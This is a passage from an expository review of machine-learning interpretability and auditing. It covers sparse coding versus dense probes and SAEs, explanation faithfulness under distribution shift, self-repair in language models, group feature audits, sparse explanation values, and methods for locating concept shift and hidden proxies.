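Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that both dense probes and SAEs have trouble when familiar concepts occur in new combinations. The example with three features and two neurons shows how a dense probe can classify the training data perfectly and still fail on new combinations.

Suppose the task is to decide whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. In training, feature 1 always appears with feature 2, and feature 3 also appears only with feature 2. A dense probe can ignore feature 2 by reading the direction at right angles to it. Features 1 and 3 point opposite ways along this direction, so the probe's reading is proportional to

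strength of feature 1 − strength of feature 3

The two never occur together in training, so the probe is always right there. If they do occur together, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, the difference is 0.1 and the probe wrongly answers no. If both strengths are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probe is right 62.5% of the time and detects only a quarter of the cases where the answer is yes.

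Someone who knows the three directions and that at most two features are active can still solve the problem. The state lies between the directions of features 1 and 3, and no other pair can produce it with positive strengths, so the strengths must be 0.9 and 0.8. Sparse coding does this by searching for the best explanation of each input separately. An SAE replaces the search with one fast calculation learned from training data.

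The difference could matter at the scale of real models. If there are a million possible concepts and 100 are active at once, sparse coding needs roughly 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical language model's internal state has around 4,000 dimensions, enough for sparse coding but not for the linear method. These figures leave out constant factors and assume that the concepts' directions are known.

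In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues held out some combinations of concepts for testing. When given the true concept directions, sparse coding reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When it had to learn the directions, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a dense probe. With many more concepts, it learned the directions badly and did worse than the dense probe. SAEs had no consistent advantage at any size, and replacing their fast calculation with a full search didn't help much, because the directions in their dictionaries were wrong.

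The researchers could not repeat the test on natural text because no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts. On eight ordinary text tasks with the small language model Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% with sparse coding, 95.6% with a dense probe and 94.6% with an SAE. Sparse coding is therefore practical for real models, but its advantage on new combinations has only been shown in simulations. The classifiers could use the whole code, so these results, like Zhang and colleagues', apply to sparse codes rather than short lists of features.

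Other work also suggests that SAEs learn poor dictionaries. In a simulation with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four leading types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents match the features a model uses.

Newer SAE designs have not yet changed the results for sparse probes much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. The design introduced in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat earlier SAEs on one standard set of probing tasks but did only marginally better than them on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

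### Explanations can fail when the data change

An auditor may use the latents to explain what a network is doing, even if nobody uses them as a classifier. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied whether such explanations stay accurate on unfamiliar data. A network's activity is usually concentrated along some main directions, and an SAE's dictionary learns to cover the main directions in its training data. A shift in the data, such as a change of language, can rotate the main directions away from those the dictionary covers.

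Suppose all the activity lies along one direction, which the dictionary covers exactly. If a shift rotates the activity by an angle θ, the dictionary misses a share sin²θ of its squared size, which is 25% for a rotation of 30 degrees. For the general case, Lim and colleagues define a faithfulness gap, which measures the distance between the dictionary's main directions and the network's new ones, and prove that

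(g/2) × gap² ≤ extra loss ≤ (r/2) × gap²

The extra loss is the activity that the dictionary misses beyond what any dictionary with the same number of main directions would miss. The number g is the difference in activity between the weakest main direction and the strongest other direction, and r is the difference between the most and least active directions overall. In the example, both are 1 and the squared gap is 0.5, so both limits are 25%. When g is above zero, any misalignment causes extra loss.

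They also propose a repair that needs only unlabelled data from the new setting. It rotates the dictionary to match the network's new main directions, then adjusts the directions of individual latents. In tests on several language models, the repaired explanations identified the parts of the internal state that affected the output at least as well as explanations from SAEs retrained on the new data.

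The repair does not change the latents' activity on any input, so a sparse probe that reads the latents would give the same answers before and after it. The "living room" latent would still not activate in French. The method improves the explanation of a network but does not make a classifier built on the latents more robust. Lim and colleagues also note that a latent's meaning may change when its direction does, so an auditor should check old labels before relying on them.

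SAEs may also help detect a shift. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that small changes in prompts can lower a language model's performance, and that measurements based on SAE latents can detect these changes in individual prompts. A designer could use these measurements to choose examples for further training and still classify with a dense model.

### Dropping fragile features

Training a network to resist attacks may also leave it with fewer internal features. In superposition, features have overlapping directions, so an attacker's small changes to many features can add up to a large shift in another. Suppose one feature's direction overlaps with those of 99 others by 0.1 each. Changing each of the others by 0.05 in the harmful direction shifts the first feature's reading by 99 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.5, without changing that feature directly. Gorton and Lewis found in 2025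 that adversarial examples exploit superposition and that adversarial training reduces it.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests that robust networks use less superposition because they store fewer features. In its experiment, a small network had to store 100 features in 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Thirty features were robust, meaning they had large values, and 70 were fragile, meaning they had small values. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 fragile features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest levels. The adversarially trained network still used superposition because it had to store 30 features in 20 neurons.

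The clean split partly reflects how Elimadi built the data. At the highest sparsity, a robust feature has a value of about 5.7 when active and a fragile one about 0.19, while the attacker can change the input by roughly 0.9 in total. The attacker can easily erase or invent a fragile feature but can hardly affect a robust one, so the network gains little by storing the fragile ones. Features in real networks probably don't fall into two such distinct groups. The network also reconstructs its input rather than classifying it, so the experiment doesn't measure how much useful information a classifier would lose.

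Still, this mechanism can make a network both more robust and reliant on fewer features. The training method selects features by how well they survive an attack, whereas a sparse probe selects them by how well they separate the training examples. Elimadi leaves open whether less superposition makes real networks noticeably easier to interpret.

### Transformers with few weights

A designer can also make a network sparse from the start, so that an auditor doesn't need an SAE to untangle it afterwards. Gao and colleagues did this with their weight-sparse transformers, which seem to rely mostly on a small circuit for each task studied. When the researchers deleted a circuit's few nodes and left the rest of the network intact, performance on that task fell severely. Forcing weights to zero also made the network's activations sparser, although training didn't directly target this.

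Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim provide further evidence that such networks are easier to read. Among the nonzero weights that most affected predictions, up to 20–30% in the sparse models had a short rule that also worked on a different collection of text from the one used to write it, compared with 0–3% in dense models. These rules therefore held under at least a mild change in the data. But the test measures only whether the explanations hold, and a network can remain just as easy to explain after a shift that makes it less accurate.

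No published work seems to compare how well weight-sparse and dense transformers withstand attacks or distribution shifts. Results for other kinds of sparsity don't show which of the two is more robust. Networks that concentrate their weight in a few neurons are easier to attack, but a transformer can have very few nonzero weights and still spread them over many neurons.

A useful comparison would match sparse and dense transformers for ordinary performance, then attack both and test them on unfamiliar text. Matching matters because weight-sparse models predict text less well than dense models of the same size, so a sparse model could look fragile just because it is less capable. Gao and colleagues also train sparse models together with bridges, which translate between the internal states of a sparse model and an existing dense one. Researchers could use the bridges to check whether a change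 that fools one model affects the corresponding features in the other.

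## Can a model that spreads its reliance still be audited?

A model that spreads its reliance can still be audited, though with more difficulty, mainly because the usual tests examine one feature at a time. Auditors can also test features in groups, explain single decisions, or study only what changed when the model stopped working well, and none of these methods requires a sparse model. A designer can therefore spread a model's reliance to protect it from sparse attacks without giving up auditability altogether.

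### Why substitutes look useless

Suppose a fire alarm's score is the larger of two smoke readings plus 0.2 times a heat reading. All three readings are 1, so the score is 1.2. An auditor removes a reading by setting it to 0:

| Removed | Drop in score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| First smoke reading | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second smoke reading | 0 | 0.5 |
| Heat reading | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both smoke readings | 1 | 1 (as one group) |

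Removing either smoke reading changes nothing, because the other gives the same score. An auditor who tested one reading at a time would conclude that the alarm relies only on heat.

A Shapley value avoids this mistake by averaging how much a feature adds over every order in which the features could enter the model. Whichever smoke reading enters first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. But the values shrink as copies are added, as ridge weights do on identical thermometers, so with ten smoke readings heat would rank first again.

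The problem depends on how the model combines the copies and how the auditor removes one. If the alarm averaged the two smoke readings, setting one to 0 would lower the score by 0.5, and the auditor would notice. But if the auditor retrained the alarm without that reading, the new model could move all the weight to the other copy, and both would look useless again. Both would also look useless if the auditor replaced the missing reading with a value that fits the remaining ones, since that value would be identical to the missing one. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) contrasts this method with drawing the replacement from a random case. Random replacement can create combinations that never occur, such as thick smoke at one detector and clean air at the one beside it. Realistic replacement avoids such combinations but measures something different.

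Oh's method labels each feature by how it acts in one decision. It measures what the feature adds to a background case on its own, what the full case loses without it, and what the other features achieve alone. Each smoke reading adds 1 on its own, but removing it changes nothing because the other readings make up for it, so the method labels it "redundant". A feature that another condition has switched off also adds something on its own and nothing in the full case, but no other feature makes up for it, so the method labels it "gated". A standard measure of interaction can give the same number in both situations. On eight real datasets, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical Shapley-based attributions received different labels. In tests with known answers, the method recognised substitution and gating about three-quarters of the time, so an auditor should check a label before relying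 on it.

### Language models that make up for missing parts

Parts of a language model can also substitute for each other. Each layer adds its output to a running state, which the model converts at the end into a score for every possible next word. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the predicted word. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let later layers respond. We would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers may also depend on the original output.

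In a model with 7 billion parameters, completing 1,209 factual prompts, removing a layer usually lowered the score of the favoured word by less than the layer had directly contributed. Removing an attention layer, which moves information between words, often made a later attention layer contribute more. Other late layers, which normally lower the favoured word's score, lowered it less. For middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the loss. A middle layer that directly contributed 1 point would therefore appear to contribute about 0.3 in a removal test.

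The 70% figure is not a general rule. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, from several model families running on ordinary text. Later layers compensated for the loss of many heads, but the amount varied greatly between heads and between words. Sometimes a model predicted the right word more confidently after losing a head that had supported that word.

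Some of the compensation comes from rescaling rather than from a backup. The model rescales its state to a standard size before computing the scores, so if removing a component shrinks the state, rescaling magnifies what remains. Suppose the right word's score is 15, and the removed head contributed 0.5 of it. If rescaling magnifies the remainder by 2%, the new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of only 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

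Some model components have real backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a well-understood case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, three attention heads are mainly responsible for supplying "Mary". The model scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one, and removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

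Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant part on any score that measures parts one by one in the intact model. They instead measure each candidate's effect before and after removing the main heads, and rank the candidates by the increase. This ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the eight backups, compared with 0.60 for ordinary single removal, where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.40 when they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method finds backups for particular heads and not just heads that matter in any damaged model. To use it, the auditor must already know which heads are the main ones.

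Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the backups are not really dormant. They studied four language models judging whether statements are true, where one or two neurons carried over half of the effect. They varied the signal λ in these core neurons from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and found that the contribution of most related parts followed a straight line:

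contribution = own part + γ × λ

With an own part of 0.5 and γ = −1.5, a neuron contributes −1 in the normal model, which counts against the verdict. Without the core signal, it contributes 0.5. The neuron follows the same rule in both cases, although it appears to have started compensating for the missing signal. Of 81 parts that the core could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

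If this is right, an auditor can learn about many backups by varying a signal slightly instead of deleting it. This doesn't contradict Gong and colleagues' proof, which shows only that a perfectly dormant backup is possible. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) fits the idea that removing a part releases an existing opposition. As ten heads that retrieve information were removed from Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew, and heads that normally suppress copied words did so less and less, until almost no suppression remained. Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose outputs were easy to link to words for truth and falsehood, so the share that follows the rule may differ elsewhere in a model.

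Compensation also complicates audits that read features from a model's internal state. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer has just added, even during normal use, when nothing has been removed. In some directions the next layer cancels the addition almost completely. A sparse autoencoder that reads the state between the two layers could therefore detect a feature that hardly affects later computation. Because removal tests can also miss important parts of a model, it is safer to use both methods than either alone.

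None of this makes a language model robust to attacks. McGrath and colleagues note that self-repair protects against a kind of internal damage that never occurs when the model is in use.

### Auditing groups of features

The simplest way to handle substitutes is to remove them together. In the fire alarm, removing the smoke readings as a group lowers the score by 1, and treating them as one feature gives a Shapley value of 1, however many copies there are. Choosing the groups is hard because there are so many possible ones. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the three main heads and eight backups are one of about 10^16 possible sets of eleven.

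Auditors can narrow the search by grouping features whose values nearly always agree. Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) do this in *SeqMaestro*, with a system that looks for readable rules in DNA and RNA. In one task, they predicted which stretches of mouse DNA are the first to regain a gene-silencing mark after a cell copies its DNA. They fitted nine readable models, each cut down to ten features. Six of the models used the density of CpG, a C followed by a G, but expressed it in eight ways, such as a plain count or a ratio of the observed number to the expected one. The system merged these into one concept because they gave nearly identical values on the same sequences. An auditor who compared the feature lists word by word would have seen much less agreement between the models. CpG density alone scored 0.84 at ranking new sequences.

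The system then tests whether a feature reappears when the system fits the models to random halves of the data, whether the feature predicts the answer on new sequences, and whether a model loses accuracy without it. The last test removes one feature at a time, so it can still understate the importance of features that substitute for each other within a model. In a task on how cells edit RNA, for example, one model used five overlapping measures of how often the letters C and U appear before a certain point. Two of the five still passed all three tests, which suggests that they were not complete substitutes.

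Group audits help an auditor find out what a model relies on, and they work on dense models. The auditor can also group features by meaning, as with the components from one software package in the malware explanation. But features that agree in the data may play different roles in the model, and features that rarely agree may be substitutes. Features in a group may also stop agreeing when the data change. Saveliev and colleagues add that none of their tests can generally distinguish a cause from a proxy, so an auditor who finds that a model relies on a group still doesn't know which member, if any, causes the outcome.

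### How few features explain one decision?

Sun and colleagues, who gave the example of the loan refused for lack of a credit history, count the features behind one decision with their Sparse Explanation Value (SEV). It compares the applicant with a reference case that has typical values and the opposite outcome, and it comes in two versions:

- SEV− is the smallest number of the applicant's features that we must reset to typical values to reverse the decision.
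- SEV+ is the smallest number of the applicant's features that we must give the reference case to produce the same decision.

To compute SEV−, a program resets each feature alone, then every pair, then every triple, and stops at the first reset that reverses the decision. With 20 features there are 20 single resets and 190 pairs, far fewer than the million or so possible combinations. Because it tests resets jointly, the search works even when features can substitute for one another. If the fire alarm sounds when its score is above 0.5, SEV− is 2, because both smoke readings must be reset to silence it, and SEV+ is 1, because either reading is enough to set it off. For toy scorer B, which puts a weight of 0.01 on each of 100 features, the same threshold gives an SEV− of 50 and an SEV+ of 51, so the decision has no short explanation of either kind.

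Trained models are rarely that even. Sun and colleagues measured three kinds of model that nobody had made sparse: logistic regression with an ℓ2 penalty, a small neural network and boosted trees. The ranges show the averages for the three models:

| Dataset | Features | SEV− | SEV+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (loan risk) | 20 | 1.5–1.8 | 1.0–1.1 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 7 | 1.1–1.5 | 1.0–1.1 |
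| Adult (income) | 14 | 1.2 | 2.3–3.0 |
| MIMIC-III (deaths in hospital) | 14 | 1.2 | 4.3–5.3 |
| FICO (loan risk) | 23 | 2.8–3.6 | 1.0–1.3 |

On every dataset, at least one of the two explanations is very short on average. Making the whole model sparse shortens the explanations only slightly. On the Adult data, a logistic regression with 88% of its weights at zero had an average SEV+ of 1.95, compared with 2.30 for one with almost none at zero.

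However, a low SEV− also means that a model is easy to fool. If resetting one feature reverses a decision, an attacker who can set that feature to its typical value needs only one change, and an attacker who can use other values may do at least as well. The models with an SEV− of about 1.2 therefore use many features, but resetting just one of them is enough to reverse most decisions. They show that a dense model can be easy to explain, but not that it can also be robust to sparse attacks.

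SEV+ doesn't have this drawback in the same direction. An alarm with ten smoke detectors has an SEV+ of 1 because one reading is enough to sound it, but an attacker must disable all ten to silence it. The FICO models show a mild version of this, since one reason is enough for the decision but about three features must be reset to change it. The protection works only one way, because a single false reading can still set off the alarm.

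Designers can also train models to have shorter explanations. Sun and colleagues added a term to the training objective and often brought the average length close to 1. They describe the performance loss as negligible, but the neural network's accuracy on the FICO data fell from 72% to 67% as its SEV− fell from 2.8 to 1.5. Lowering SEV− also reduces the number of changes an attacker needs, so a designer worried about evasion should not lower it.

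Some decisions can't be explained when explanations may use only certain features. When Sun and colleagues excluded sex and age from the explanations of a linear COMPAS model, 34% of the high-risk predictions stayed the same even after they reset every other feature. Special training reduced that share to 3% and lowered accuracy from 68% to 65%. They warn that excluding features from explanations may hide a model's bias, because the excluded features can still affect its predictions.

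SEV explains one decision to the person it affects, but doesn't establish what the model relies on in other decisions. A different choice of typical values can change the explanation. There may also be more than one shortest explanation, so two applicants with the same record could receive different reasons that are both true. And resetting some features to their typical values may be impossible in reality, because changing one feature would also change others.

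### A sparse last layer on a dense network

If a network's dense last layer gave equal weight to 2,000 equally active internal features, an auditor who studied ten of them would cover 0.5% of the decision. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* keeps the rest of the network dense and refits only this layer with an elastic net, so each class depends on a short list of features. The method works on any network whose last layer is linear.

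The study's experiments test whether people can predict the model's output, spot spurious correlations, and confirm the causes of its mistakes. The last two tasks are closer to a real audit than the first. If a short list of features for "dog" includes one that responds to grass, a person can suspect that the model relies on grass and test this on dogs indoors. In a dense layer, the same feature could be hard to find among many others with similar weights.

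This is a partial compromise, since reliance stays spread over the pixels and becomes concentrated only at the last step. The auditor learns which internal features the decision uses, but not how the rest of the network computes them or which small changes to an image would alter them. The refitted model is also different from the original, so an audit of it applies to the model in use only if the designer deploys the sparse version. The new layer may be easier or harder to attack than the old one.

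### Finding what changed after a shift

Sometimes an auditor doesn't need to understand the whole model, only why it has started to fail. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, propose a method for this called SGShift. It leaves the old model unchanged, however complicated it is, and uses labelled cases from the new setting to learn a correction:

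new score = old model's score + δ·x

An ℓ1 penalty sets most entries of δ to zero, and the remaining ones identify the features whose link to the outcome has changed. There may be only a few of these, even when the model spreads its reliance evenly over many features. Suppose scorer B was accurate in its old setting, and in the new one a single feature's effect changes from 0.01 to −0.2. Explaining the whole model takes 100 weights, but the correction needs just one, −0.21.

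Real failures often have this form. On three medical datasets, corrections that used less than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance, and some needed only one feature. Lyu and colleagues also tested models that predict income in one American state after training in another. They found 87 cases where a changed link between features and income had lowered performance. Corrections using fewer than half of the features could recover performance in all 87 cases, and many needed under 5%.

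To test whether the method names the right features, chosen features were altered in simulated data. A version with extra protection against false findings adds a synthetic copy of each feature, which has the same relationships to the other features but no link of its own to the outcome. A feature counts as changed only if the correction uses it clearly more than its copy. This version scored 0.86 to 0.99 at ranking the altered features, while three rival methods reached at most 0.83. It still scored 0.82 to 0.95 when over 60% of the features had changed, so its ranking is useful even when the change isn't sparse.

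One real example compares predictions of COVID-19 hospitalisation before and after the Omicron variant. The top feature was respiratory failure. Its correction was negative, which agrees with other evidence that Omicron caused less severe lung disease. An auditor could show this result to a doctor without explaining the rest of the model.

SGShift helps an auditor find the source of errors after a shift, which is only one part of an audit. It needs labelled cases from the new setting, and it doesn't show what the model relied on before or which feature will fail next. If the old model was already wrong about a feature, the correction may fix that mistake and make it look like an effect of the shift, though another version of the method is meant to separate the two. When features overlap, the ℓ1 penalty can put the correction on one and leave out another. Lyu and colleagues don't claim that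 the basic method finds exactly the right set of features, or that the features it selects cause the outcome.

### Showing that a model does not use something

Auditors often have to show that a model does not rely on something, such as a forbidden characteristic. This is especially hard when the model spreads its reliance across many features, because effects too small to notice individually can add up to a large one.

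Oh's labels show how this can happen. By default, the method labels a feature inactive if its effects are no larger than a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output. Suppose a model gives equal weight to 200 independent features, each of which is 1 in half of cases and 0 in the rest. With weights of 0.005, the output has a standard deviation of about 0.035, so the threshold is 0.0035. Replacing one feature with a random value changes the output by 0.0025 on average. The method would therefore label all 200 features inactive, although together they completely determine the output.

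If 50 of those features are weak proxies for race, an auditor who tests them one at a time would find nothing, but resetting all 50 together could move the score by up to 0.25. The auditor must first identify the proxies, and overlooking any would leave part of the reliance undetected. Comparing the model's outputs for people of different races would reveal the combined effect, but not which features produced it. A sparse model would give the auditor fewer possible proxies to check.
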